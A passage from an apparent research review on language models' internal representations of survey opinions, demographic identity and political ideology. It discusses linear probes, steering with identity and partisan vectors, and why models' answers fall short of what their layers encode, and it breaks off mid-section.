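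The example is close to what Wang and colleagues plotted. They randomly assigned each simulated respondent one of five languages, so language accounts for some unknown part of the spread. All the plots use one question about corruption. Just before the model answers, the vector at the last token has to determine the answer, so the vectors for respondents who are about to give the same number may end up close together, whoever the respondents are. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), a study of how language models settle on an answer, cites evidence that the top layer of these models moves partway towards "neural collapse", in which vectors gather around the average of their class and the classes become easier to tell apart.

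Robbani's measurements show that vectors that are close together can still be informative. At layer 17 of Mistral-7B, the cosine distance between any two groups defined by the same pair of traits never exceeded 0.12. Yet the ranking of these distances correlated with the survey distances at 0.46 for age and party, and at 0.49 for education and income.

Ball and colleagues also found that linear probes could read political information from late layers. They trained the probes to recognise statements of political parties in seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using party positions from six countries. After comparing several ranges of layers, they chose relative depths of 0.5 to 0.9 because the probes' selectivity was most reliable there. They call this range a robust default rather than an optimum. Recognising a party's position differs from predicting survey shares.

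A less reassuring way to reconcile the two results is that Wang and colleagues kept the question fixed, while the probes compared vectors across many questions. If differences between groups faded in the upper layers but differences between questions remained, a probe that relied mainly on the question would still have a flat curve. Fidelity hardly falls in the last quarter of the layers, which is evidence against this explanation, but it was measured on prompts without a survey question. Robbani found lower fidelity for five of the six pairs of traits when the prompt included one. Wang and colleagues trained no probes, but probes that predict respondents' traits at each layer, with the question and language held fixed, would directly test whether identities become indistinguishable.

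### Adding identity vectors to the layers

Wang and colleagues tried to counter the contraction by adding vectors for demographic traits to the residual stream, a form of steering. To build them, they had GPT-4o write 40 questions related to each trait and five persona instructions for each of its values. For income, one persona works two minimum-wage jobs and struggles to pay the rent. The model under study answered the questions in each persona, and the researchers averaged its vectors over the tokens of the answers. The identity vector for value $j$ of trait $k$ is the average for that value minus the average over all values of the trait:

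$$d_{k,j} = \bar h_{k,j} - \bar h_k$$

The subtraction removes whatever the answers have in common, such as the topic of income. When the model later simulates a respondent, the vector is added at a chosen layer together with random noise:

$$\tilde h = h + d_{k,j} + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is meant to represent differences between people with the same traits. The prompt still contains a written profile of the respondent in one of the five languages, and the method also adds a vector for that language at the last layer. Wang and colleagues call this a "value vector", although they trained it only to predict ordinary text in the language.

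The test used 259 questions from the World Values Survey and 100 simulated respondents, each based on a real one. The table gives the KL divergence between the simulated and human answers. SimVBG is an earlier method in which the model writes a life story for each respondent before answering.

| Model | No profile | Profile in the prompt | SimVBG | Identity vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.39 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
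| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.29 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 24B | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

In all four models, the error with identity vectors was lowest for questions on social attitudes, trust, migration and security, and highest for questions on politics and corruption.

These improvements are large, but the comparison lacks a blind guess as a baseline. Some of the gain surely comes from making the answers less uniform. Sampling at a high temperature, which only makes the choice of answer more random, reduced the error in Mistral 24B from 1.02 to 0.71, more than the written profile did. Leaving the noise out of the full method raised the error from 0.40 to 0.57 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.48 to 0.72 in Qwen2.5-7B. Leaving out the demographic vectors raised it more, to 0.67 and 0.97 respectively, so they probably contribute something beyond randomness.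 A control with random vectors of the same length would make this clearer.

Wang and colleagues report no separate scores for demographic groups, so their results show that the simulated population as a whole became more realistic, but not whether simulated Catholics, for example, answered more like real Catholics. The wider spread of vectors in the upper layers doesn't show that the method restored lost identities either, because adding different vectors and noise to each respondent would widen the spread anyway.

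### The choice of layers for different traits

The method adds different traits at different layers. Living with one's parents and being the main earner go into lower layers, and religion and immigration status go into intermediate ones. Gender, marital status, education, employment, occupation, type of employer, finances and social class go into upper layers. Wang and colleagues justify this by arguing that lower layers handle practical constraints, intermediate layers frame the problem, and upper layers determine the final stance.

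The choice itself was empirical. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, they added each trait's vector at every layer in turn and kept the layer with the lowest KL divergence. They then compared the resulting assignment with alternatives in the same model:

| Where the vectors go | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Chosen layer for each trait | 0.484 |
| All chosen layers moved down by two | 0.486 |
| All chosen layers moved up by two | 0.550 |
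| All vectors at a relative depth of 0.5 | 0.980 |
| All vectors at a relative depth of 0.7 | 0.531 |
| All vectors at a relative depth of 0.8 | 0.685 |
| Random layers, two attempts | 1.047 and 1.409 |

Depth clearly matters, because both random assignments did worse than leaving the demographic vectors out, which gave 0.971, and adding them all halfway up gave no benefit. The exact layers are much less certain. Moving every vector down two layers changed the error by less than 0.002, while drawing new samples of 100 respondents gave errors from 0.436 to 0.505. Picking the best of 28 layers for each trait also tends to select layers that did well by chance, and the paper doesn't describe using a separate set of questions to choose them.

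The best support comes from the other three models, which were not used to choose the layers. Wang and colleagues transferred the assignment to them by relative depth and compared it with adding all the vectors at relative depth 0.7. The transferred assignment gave an error of 0.40 rather than 0.52 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 rather than 0.77 in Qwen2.5-14B, but only 0.56 rather than 0.58 in Mistral 24B. Spreading the vectors over several depths therefore seems to help, at least in two of the three models.

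These experiments do not test the proposed division of labour, because they measure where adding a vector improves the answers, and the model may represent the trait at a different depth. The two depths may be far apart. In the 32-layer models studied by Jahanparast and colleagues, opinion information was fully readable before the halfway point. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the three single depths tested for adding identity vectors was 70% of the way through the layers.

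## Why a model's answers fall short of what its layers contain

In a 32-layer model, a linear probe predicts survey answers nearly as well about halfway through as it does at any layer, and it is still about as accurate after the last layer. The model's own answers match the surveys much less closely. Jahanparast and colleagues measured this difference and attributed it to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the last vector into token scores. The difference is large for the answer letters they scored, but it is less certain what causes it and how much of it concerns the groups named in the prompts.

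### The size of the gap

The gap is the percentage by which KL divergence falls when the probe's prediction replaces the model's answer probabilities. The machine-generated summary of the paper by Jahanparast and colleagues lists it for each model:

| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 50% |
| Vicuna-7B | 82% | 71% |

The abstract's figure of 52–66% matches the row for Llama. A probe has more room to improve on a model's answers when those answers are worse, so Vicuna's larger percentages do not mean that its layers contain more information. Vicuna is a chat model, and tuning for chat can make survey answers worse. Robbani measured the average Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and the survey as 0.37 for Mistral-7B and 0.66 for an instruction-tuned version.

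Jahanparast and colleagues also compared the probes with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small additional matrices alongside them. The probes achieved at least 85% of LoRA's improvement. According to the abstract, they require nearly 300 times less computation, but this figure seems to refer to the number of trained weights, which is 278 times smaller for the probes. Both methods still have to run every prompt through the model.

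Comparing a probe with LoRA helps to explain what fine-tuning does. Suh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on survey data brought models' answers up to 46% closer to people's, but it was unclear whether the models had learned anything new about public opinion. A probe does not change the model's layers, so if it nearly matches LoRA, most of LoRA's improvement does not require the layers to learn anything new. The probe itself still learns from the answers to several hundred survey questions.

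### The case against the unembedding

The information survives to the last layer, and only the final normalisation and the unembedding come between that layer's vector and the answer, so the information missing from the answer must be lost in those steps.

Jahanparast and colleagues trained only the unembedding of Llama 3.1 8B on survey data. The KL divergence of the model's answers fell by 61.8% on two-option questions and 46.4% on three-option questions, close to the probes' reductions of 66% and 52%. These reductions were 75–78% as large as LoRA's.

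The experiment is less independent of the probes than it looks. The unembedding has about 525 million weights, but only the rows for the answer letters affect how the model divides its probability between them. For a question with two options, the original model, the retrained model and a probe on the last layer compute the log of the odds as

$$(u_A - u_B) \cdot x_L, \qquad (u'_A - u'_B) \cdot x_L, \qquad (\theta_1 - \theta_2) \cdot x_L$$

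where $u'$ marks the retrained rows and $x_L$ is the normalised last vector. The second and third expressions are the same kind of function, fitted to the same kind of data. Retraining the unembedding therefore amounts to training a probe on the last layer and storing it in the rows for "A" and "B". Once a last-layer probe had succeeded, the retraining was almost bound to succeed too.

It also shows only that a repair in the unembedding is enough. A new scale can correct a thermometer that contains too much mercury, but the old scale was not the fault. In this case there is always an equivalent repair elsewhere. Write $d$ for the original difference $u_A - u_B$ and $d + \delta$ for the retrained one. Now leave the unembedding alone and change the vector instead:

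$$x'_L = x_L + \frac{\delta \cdot x_L}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$$

The original unembedding then gives

$$d \cdot x'_L = d \cdot x_L + \delta \cdot x_L = (d + \delta) \cdot x_L$$

which is exactly the result of the retrained one. A simple linear edit to the last vector would have closed the gap equally well.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) describe a repair of this kind in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*. They studied questions with a right answer, which models often get wrong even when a probe can read the right answer from their vectors. In the residual stream, they found one set of directions that holds the right answer and another that determines the model's choice. Their method, KAPPA, aligns the two while the model runs. It narrowed the gap between the probe's answers and the model's without retraining the unembedding.

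Changing either the unembedding or the late layers can repair the shortfall, so where the fault lies depends on which part should be responsible for getting opinion information into the answer. The unembedding has one fixed vector for "A", used for every exam question, survey and sentence in which that token might come next, while the layers compute a new vector for each prompt. It seems at least as reasonable to attribute the shortfall to the late layers, for not moving the opinion information onto the directions that the unembedding reads, as to the unembedding itself.

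A more informative experiment would retrain the unembedding on multiple-choice questions unrelated to opinion and test it on surveys. If that closed the gap, the original matrix would have a general problem with answer letters. If only retraining on survey data closed it, the new rows would probably have learned something specific to surveys.

### What the probes add to the answers

One possible explanation of the gap is overconfidence, which temperature scaling corrects by dividing all the scores by one number $T$:

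$$p_k \propto \exp(z_k / T)$$

A temperature $T$ of about 3.5 turns a 95/5 split into 70/30. But the order of the options stays the same, so the method cannot correct a model that favours the wrong one.

Overconfidence explains little of the gap in Mistral-7B. When Robbani fitted a temperature to the model's answers for groups defined by age and party, the average Wasserstein distance from the survey only fell from 0.300 to 0.298, while a probe's distance was 0.211. Across the six pairs of traits, the probes came 22–30% closer to the survey than the model's answers and did better on 65–68% of items.

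Overconfidence may explain more of the gap that Jahanparast and colleagues measured, because KL divergence penalises it more heavily than Wasserstein distance does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, raising the sampling temperature alone cut the KL divergence of Mistral 24B's answers by 30%.

Robbani's probes outperformed the model's answers because they better predicted how people in general answer each question, not because they captured more about the groups. They did worse than the baseline that ignored groups, and they could hardly rank the groups within a question. The model's own answers ranked the groups at least as well, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.11.

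Leaving out one group at a time can reverse the order in that ranking test. Suppose three groups agree with a statement at rates of 60%, 50% and 40%. A baseline that predicts each group's rate from the average of the other two gives 45%, 50% and 55%, which ranks the groups exactly backwards. In Robbani's data, this baseline reached a correlation of about −0.99. Robbani avoided the problem by splitting the groups into halves for this test.

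The two studies also held out different things:

| | Jahanparast and colleagues | Robbani |
|---|---|---|
| New in the test data | Questions | Groups |
| Seen in training | The same groups' answers to other questions | Other groups' answers to the same questions |

Robbani's probe could learn in training that most groups favour a certain option on a question, and then predict the same option for the new group. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the survey data rather than from Mistral-7B. Jahanparast and colleagues ruled this out by testing on new questions, so their result is better evidence that a model computes something about how people will answer. It is weaker evidence about differences between groups, because a probe could have scored well by making nearly the same prediction for all 22.

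A probe might still rank familiar groups correctly, even though Robbani failed to rank unfamiliar ones. After hundreds of examples of Republicans' answers, it might learn how the model's vectors distinguish Republicans from Democrats and apply this to a new question. A simple test would be to replace the 22 predictions for each test question with their average and measure the error again. If the error stayed the same, the probes' whole advantage would come from what they learned about the questions rather than the groups.

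Answers seem to lose some group information. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tested models with personas on OpinionQA, a moral judgement task and a visual preference task. Personas from human groups that differed greatly often produced very similar outputs, and on all three tasks the distances between groups in the models' outputs correlated weakly or negatively with the human distances. Inside Mistral-7B, Robbani found correlations of up to 0.63 after correcting for the choice of the best head. The models and measures differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But a model could well represent roughly which groups resemble each other while its answers hardly show it, even if that representation is too coarse to predict who agrees with a particular statement.

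### The choice of output

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as the model's answer. Jahanparast and colleagues used the probabilities of the answer letters, but a researcher can also ask the model what percentage of the group would choose each option.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared letter probabilities with written percentages on the World Values Survey, using three models of 32 to 72 billion parameters to play people from 66 countries and regions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the letter probabilities scored 0.765 to 0.804 and the written percentages 0.843 to 0.875. This improvement required no probe, training or access to the model's layers.

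Most of the difference between the letter probabilities and the written percentages came from the shape of the distributions. The letter probabilities were far too concentrated, with an average entropy (a measure of spread) of 0.17 to 0.51, against 0.766 for the human answers. The written percentages were slightly too flat, at 0.83 to 0.87. The two methods did about equally well when Liu and colleagues compared only the most likely answer with the most popular human one.

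A flat distribution can score well because a country's real answers are also spread evenly. When OLMo-3.1-32B was not instructed to play a particular country, its percentages matched Mongolia's answers second best among the 66 countries and regions. The model was trained on almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options.

Liu and colleagues treat the percentages as a measure of a model's knowledge and the letter probabilities as a measure of its behavior. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of the questions. The percentages are the better output for a pollster who wants a forecast, but in a simulation where each artificial respondent picks a letter, they describe answers that the model may never give.

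Results for US surveys are similar. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used 84 questions on political issues and found that asking directly for a group's distribution generally predicted it better than simulating individuals one at a time. The most relevant comparison for the probes would be with percentages written by the same 7 to 8 billion parameter models. Smaller models may be worse at writing sensible percentages, so the gap between probes and answers may not shrink as much as results from larger models suggest.

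Even the letter probabilities can be misleading. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined a software library that shows a model a possible answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True". For 496 of 500 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B's most likely response was a letter from A to D. For 215 of those, the letter was C or D, which the true-or-false question did not offer, so the model was apparently answering the original question instead. A survey researcher who rescales the letter probabilities to add up to 1 would not notice a similar mistake, because rescaling hides how likely the model was to write any of those letters.

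A model's final token scores can also contain information that the scores for the answer options lack. When Fedzechkina and colleagues added the scores of other likely tokens to those for "yes" and "no", probes recovered more about the image, including the material and size of an object that the question identified only by colour and shape. The unembedding matrix produces all these scores, so it had not removed this information. The same could be true of surveys, in which case part of the gap between a model's answers and what its layers contain comes from looking only at the scores for the answer letters.

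### The same dispute over facts

Researchers were arguing about whether models know more facts than they state before they asked the same about opinions and values. Facts make the comparison easier because each question has a right answer. Gekhman and colleagues (2025) pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one, and define a model's knowledge of the question as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct phrasings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly has a knowledge of 5/6. They call the result external knowledge when the scores come from the probabilities of the output tokens, and internal knowledge when they come from the model's intermediate computations.

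In three open models, internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by an average of 40%. In some cases, a model's internal scores ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in every pair, but the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* describes a milder form of the problem, in which models answered wrongly or said they were unsure, but the correct answer was often among the most probable output tokens. Researchers can recover such an answer from the output probabilities without a probe.

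The closest factual parallel to survey shares is *Revealing economic facts* (2025), which estimated economic statistics with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A linear model fitted to the hidden states with only a few dozen labelled examples was often more accurate than the language model's written estimate, especially for less common statistics. Estimates from the hidden states were also more accurate when the labelled examples came only from other statistics. In that test, as with the held-out survey questions, the method could not simply repeat its training answers.

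Other work casts doubt on how much is hidden, because a probe may detect only the model's confidence, which the output already shows. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that across 14 models, controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the signal probes gave about the quality of a model's decisions. The rest could not be recovered from the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding hidden states to everything available from the output gave small but reliable gains in detecting errors on multiple-choice questions. The gains were 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

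The signal may also come from the question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states were at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt at predicting whether an answer would be correct, and that difference was within the noise. The paper's explanation is plausible: the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its vectors must encode that, but correctness depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. Similarly, in surveys, the vectors must determine an answer letter, but they need not contain the share of Southerners who chose it.

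*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's vectors contain anything that another model's do not. Probes were trained to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either its own vectors or those of a different model that had read the same question. The model's own vectors gave no consistent advantage on the full test sets. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on Gemma's vectors can predict Llama's success by predicting Gemma's, which could hide an advantage. On the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own vectors gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

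One could adapt this test to surveys by training the same probe on vectors from a text embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text but does not answer questions. If that probe predicted the survey shares as well as the probe on Llama, the Llama result would be weak evidence that Llama had computed anything particular about public opinion.

The result also depends on how researchers ask the model. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave a model each question with one candidate answer and recorded a vector from a layer about 70% of the way through the model. They averaged the difference between the vectors for right and wrong answers over 50 questions, then chose the new candidate whose vector lay furthest along that direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method beat the models' own choices by up to 32 percentage points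 on factual benchmarks and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They concluded that the models contained more information about correctness than their outputs reflected.

The model's "own choice" was the candidate whose words it assigned the highest probability after the question. This is a weak way to elicit an answer, since it can favour common wording and the model is never given the candidates together. A model given all the options and asked to pick a letter might do much better, so the comparison may overstate how much the outputs leave out. The survey probes do not have this problem, because they outperformed the answers of models that were given all the options.

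## Political ideology in the middle layers

Researchers who study political ideology often reduce opinions on many questions to one number, a position on a left-right scale. This is easier to look for inside a model than a full distribution of answers. They can read the position best from the middle layers onwards, at about the depth where probes begin to predict survey answers well. Some have also shifted a model's activations along this scale to see whether its text changes.

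### Ideology scores for members of Congress

Kim and colleagues took their labels from DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure in political science that fits a statistical model to recorded votes and gives each lawmaker a score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). They used the scores of 552 people from the 116th Congress (2019–2021). They asked three chat models for a statement by each politician and started each reply with "In 2019, [name] said that".

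They then trained a separate probe on each of a model's 1,024 attention heads, using ridge regression. If $y_i$ is the score of lawmaker $i$ and $x_i$ is the head's activation for that lawmaker's prompt, the probe's weights $\theta$ minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - \theta \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit the quirks of a few hundred lawmakers. The researchers trained each probe on half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and actual scores. The last column comes from a later test on news outlets.

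| Model | Best head | Layer of best head | Top ten heads in layers 10–20 | Best 32 heads combined | News outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 15 | 9 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 16 | 8 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 24 | 5 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

In all three models, many or most heads in layers 10 to 20 reached about 0.8. Vicuna's best head is in layer 24, but a head in layer 17 scored 0.859, so the exact location of the best head matters little. Still, half of Vicuna's ten best heads are above layer 20, so they are less concentrated in the middle layers than those of the other two models.

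These numbers measure what each head adds at its own layer. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, so it can stay equally informative in late layers even as the heads become less informative.

### How much of the correlation comes from party

Kim and colleagues found that nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, so the probes could not fit arbitrary labels well.

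A correlation of 0.85 looks like a precise ranking of lawmakers, but party alone accounts for much of it. Suppose that the two parties are equal in size, that every Republican is more conservative than every Democrat, and that a probe separates the parties perfectly. If $r$ is the average rank correlation within a party, the overall rank correlation is

$$\rho = 0.75 + 0.25\,r$$

A probe that separated lawmakers perfectly by party but ordered the members of each party at random would have an overall correlation of 0.75. Under these assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 means a correlation of only 0.4 within the parties.

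Kim and colleagues report only overall correlations, which can hide weaker correlations within each party. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (2023) describes a ranking of US senators built from ChatGPT's pairwise comparisons. The ranking correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, but at 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

Party also complicates another check, in which Kim and colleagues scrambled the order of the lawmakers by replacing each score $y$ with $\sin(10y)$. The best probes still reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.56. However, a Democrat at −0.4 gets a new score of 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96, so a probe that detected only party could still predict the scrambled scores fairly well.

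### From lawmakers to news outlets

The models had probably seen DW-NOMINATE scores in training text, so the probes might have picked up memorised scores rather than a general representation of left and right. To test this, Kim and colleagues asked the models for statements from 400 US news outlets and applied the probes without retraining them. The predictions correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels rate outlets from left to right. Memorised scores for politicians would not help to place news outlets, so this is good evidence that the models represent both along a shared direction.

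The direction transfers less well to political parties outside the United States. Across 411 of them, the correlation with an established left–right measure was 0.531 in Llama 2. The correlation was above 0.84 for New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, but weak or negative for some other countries.

### Steering early and late layers

Kim and colleagues then used the probes for steering. As a model wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control, they changed the activations of its most predictive heads:

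$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Values outside this range made most of the text incoherent. GPT-4o rated the slant of 1,134 short essays. Ten people, some from each party and some from neither, rated 21 of the essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

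The correlation between $\alpha$ and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering was most reliable for essays on immigration and abortion, and least reliable for those on free speech and trust in science. It also worked on two events that occurred after Llama 2's training data ended, with correlations of about 0.47, so the model was not just repeating memorised positions.

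The effect depended heavily on depth. In Llama 2, changing heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while changing heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022, effectively zero. The model wrote that marriage should be only between a man and a woman after a conservative push in the earlier layers, but still called same-sex marriage a fundamental right after the same push in the later layers.

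Ideology is still easy to detect in those later layers. A head in layer 26 of Llama 2 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.840, almost as high as the best head's.

The steering comparison has two limitations. It is unclear whether each set contained 96 heads or whether the researchers split the 96 best heads at layer 22. A split would have left fewer heads in the later set and weakened its steering effect. The researchers also changed only attention heads, and late MLP blocks may matter more. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identified "political neurons" in four Llama and Qwen models and found most of them in the topmost layers.

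### Tweets from members of Congress

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, one at a time, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after each layer. She then trained a logistic regression probe at each layer to predict whether a tweet's author was a Republican or a Democrat.

She scored the probes by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen Republican tweet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen Democratic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.53 to 0.70 in layers 0 to 4 and 0.67 to 0.89 in layers 5 to 13. It passed 0.92 at layer 14, a relative depth of 0.44, and then rose slowly to 0.945 by the last layer.

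This curve levels off at about the same depth as the one for survey answers, though it starts to rise earlier. That may be because some tweets contain obvious partisan words, whereas no word in a survey prompt reveals the answer shares. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) also found political information in late layers. At layer 28 of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, left, centre and right texts fell roughly in order along one direction.

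Tam used five-fold cross-validation but does not mention keeping each politician's tweets in a single fold. Even with 1,000 authors, the dataset would average about 190 tweets per author, so a random split would put nearly every author in both the training and the test data. A probe could then do well by recognising individual politicians. Tam's example of a tweet without a partisan signal is the "Happy Festivus" message that Senator Rand Paul posts every December. A probe trained on the message from earlier years could label the next one Republican without detecting anything about ideology.

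Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because each lawmaker had only one prompt and so appeared in only one half of the data. Splitting Tam's tweets by author would show how much of the AUC comes from recognising politicians, and whether the curve still levels off at layer 14.

### Why an AUC of 0.945 cannot be compared with 64.4% accuracy

When Tam asked the model directly for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4% of the time. This accuracy isn't directly comparable to the AUC of 0.945, because accuracy depends on where the model draws the line between the parties and AUC does not. A model that ranked every Republican tweet above every Democratic one, but labeled nearly all tweets Democratic, would have a perfect AUC and an accuracy close to the share of Democratic tweets.

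Tam argues that tweets without a partisan signal lower the accuracy but do not penalise the probe. In fact they lower both, but AUC less. Suppose that a third of each party's tweets have no signal and get random scores in the middle, while the probe ranks all the others correctly. Only comparisons between two unclear tweets are then down to chance, so

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \approx 0.94, \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.83$$

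On these assumptions, the probe would be about 19 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers, so the gap is probably real. But the probe had trained on a huge number of labelled tweets, probably including many by authors who also appear in the test set, while the model had no labelled examples in its prompt. A fairer comparison would compute an AUC from the model's probabilities for the two party names and test the probe on new authors.

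### Steering at layer 18

Tam chose layer 18 for steering as a practical compromise. The AUC was highest at the last layer, but no later layers could act on a change made there, and at layer 14 the partisan direction had only just stabilised. She did not compare the effects of steering at layer 18 with those at other layers. The cross-validated AUC at layer 18 was 0.935. She also gives a figure of 0.945 for this layer, which comes from projecting the tweets onto the learned direction.

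She tested 150 prompts, most of them the start of a sentence on a contested issue. After a leftward push, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with a description of fairer and more effective health care. After a rightward push, it invented a quotation in which a Republican congressman called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". The pushes also changed responses to some prompts without an obvious political topic. When asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a leftward push and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a rightward one. Its advice on which car to buy did not become noticeably partisan.

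Tam presents these effects through examples and does not rate the slant of the texts or count how many prompts moved as expected. In a companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (2026), she acknowledges that pushes sometimes moved the text the opposite way. Her experiment therefore shows that the direction can affect the text, but not how reliably. Kim and colleagues' ratings are stronger evidence of reliability.

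She also tried ablation, which removes the part of the vector $h$ that lies along the partisan direction $\hat\omega$, a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat\omega)\,\hat\omega$$

After ablation, the model produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but its other texts kept a political slant. They described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and claimed that repealing Obamacare would "lead to a public health crisis". Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread across its weights, that partisanship may be represented by more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what ablation removed.

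In the companion paper, the same model without any intervention continued the Medicare prompt with a neutral description. If the two experiments used the same prompt format, ablation made the model's continuation more partisan.

The companion paper also compares the model with its base version, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions and behave as intended. Tam found features for particular political themes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a few features from a large set. Steering the base model with a feature for attacks on President Biden made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke". The instruction-tuned model still described them neutrally.

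Tam's conclusion that this training cut the causal link between partisan directions and the text is too strong, because in her first paper she changed the tuned model's text by pushing along the full partisan direction. At the highest strength she tested, the Biden feature moved the partisan score by 1.46 and the full direction moved it by 12, so the tuned model may just need a larger push than the Biden feature gave.

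### One political axis or several

Tam's evidence that partisanship has more than one dimension is the poor performance of a simple direction at layer 18, the difference between the average Republican vector and the average Democratic one. It reached an AUC of only 0.715. But this direction ignores how the vectors vary within each party. If both parties' vectors vary in the same way, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and follow a normal distribution, the best single direction is

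$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the party averages. This can separate the parties far better than the plain difference $\mu_R - \mu_D$. The low AUC is therefore compatible with a single axis, and the probe itself did well with one.

A direction that detects ideology well may not be the best one for steering. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered with differences between average attention-head activations because earlier work had found these more effective than probe weights. They shifted models' answers in five languages on the Political Compass Test, which scores economic and social views separately.

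Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tested whether one axis is enough. They used four axes: equality versus markets, internationalism versus nationalism, liberty versus authority, and progress versus tradition. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then trained probes for each axis on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, the probes improved sharply from layer 5 onwards and were highly accurate from the middle layers. At the best layer, accuracy ranged from 92% for liberty versus authority to 99% for internationalism versus nationalism.

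They also compared the directions for different axes. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, which they class as left-wing, had a similarity of 0.85 to the direction for authority, which they class as right-wing. At layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. They conclude that the model gradually separates political concepts that it mixes up in early layers. But their method finds the main difference between paired statements without learning from left and right labels. At layer 8, where political leaning is still hard to read, that difference may be mostly stylistic.

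A probe trained on one general left–right axis lost accuracy on statements from other sources, while probes trained on separate axes remained accurate. This suggests that several axes work better than one for reading political text. The axes may still share a left–right component, and an economics probe that also worked on statements about religion would be evidence for one. The training statements came from a list of left- and right-wing terms, so the probes may partly detect vocabulary.

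Hu and colleagues tried steering Llama 3 8B at layers 3, 10 and 25 and looked at the effect on the vectors at layer 26. Very early and very late changes either pushed the vectors too far from their normal range or hardly moved them, so they chose layers 15 to 25 for their main experiments. In Mistral-7B, steering to the right on a question about taxing the rich made "negative" the likely answer in late layers. In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, which could begin a reply that the question is subjective. The researchers judged these effects from plots and individual responses, so their evidence for steering in the middle layers is weaker than the evidence from Kim and colleagues' rated essays.

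## The attention heads that carry group identity, and whether the model uses them

A model can answer as a Southerner only if attention heads carry information from the word "South" to the position where the model produces the answer letter. Jahanparast et al. and Robbani both looked for heads that represent social groups, then altered those heads' activations to see whether the model's answers changed. Jahanparast et al. found a clear effect and Robbani found a very small one, but they measured different things, so both results can be correct.

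### Features that respond to one group

Jahanparast and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer. Its input $a$ joins the outputs of all the layer's attention heads into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which the encoder turns into 2,048 features:

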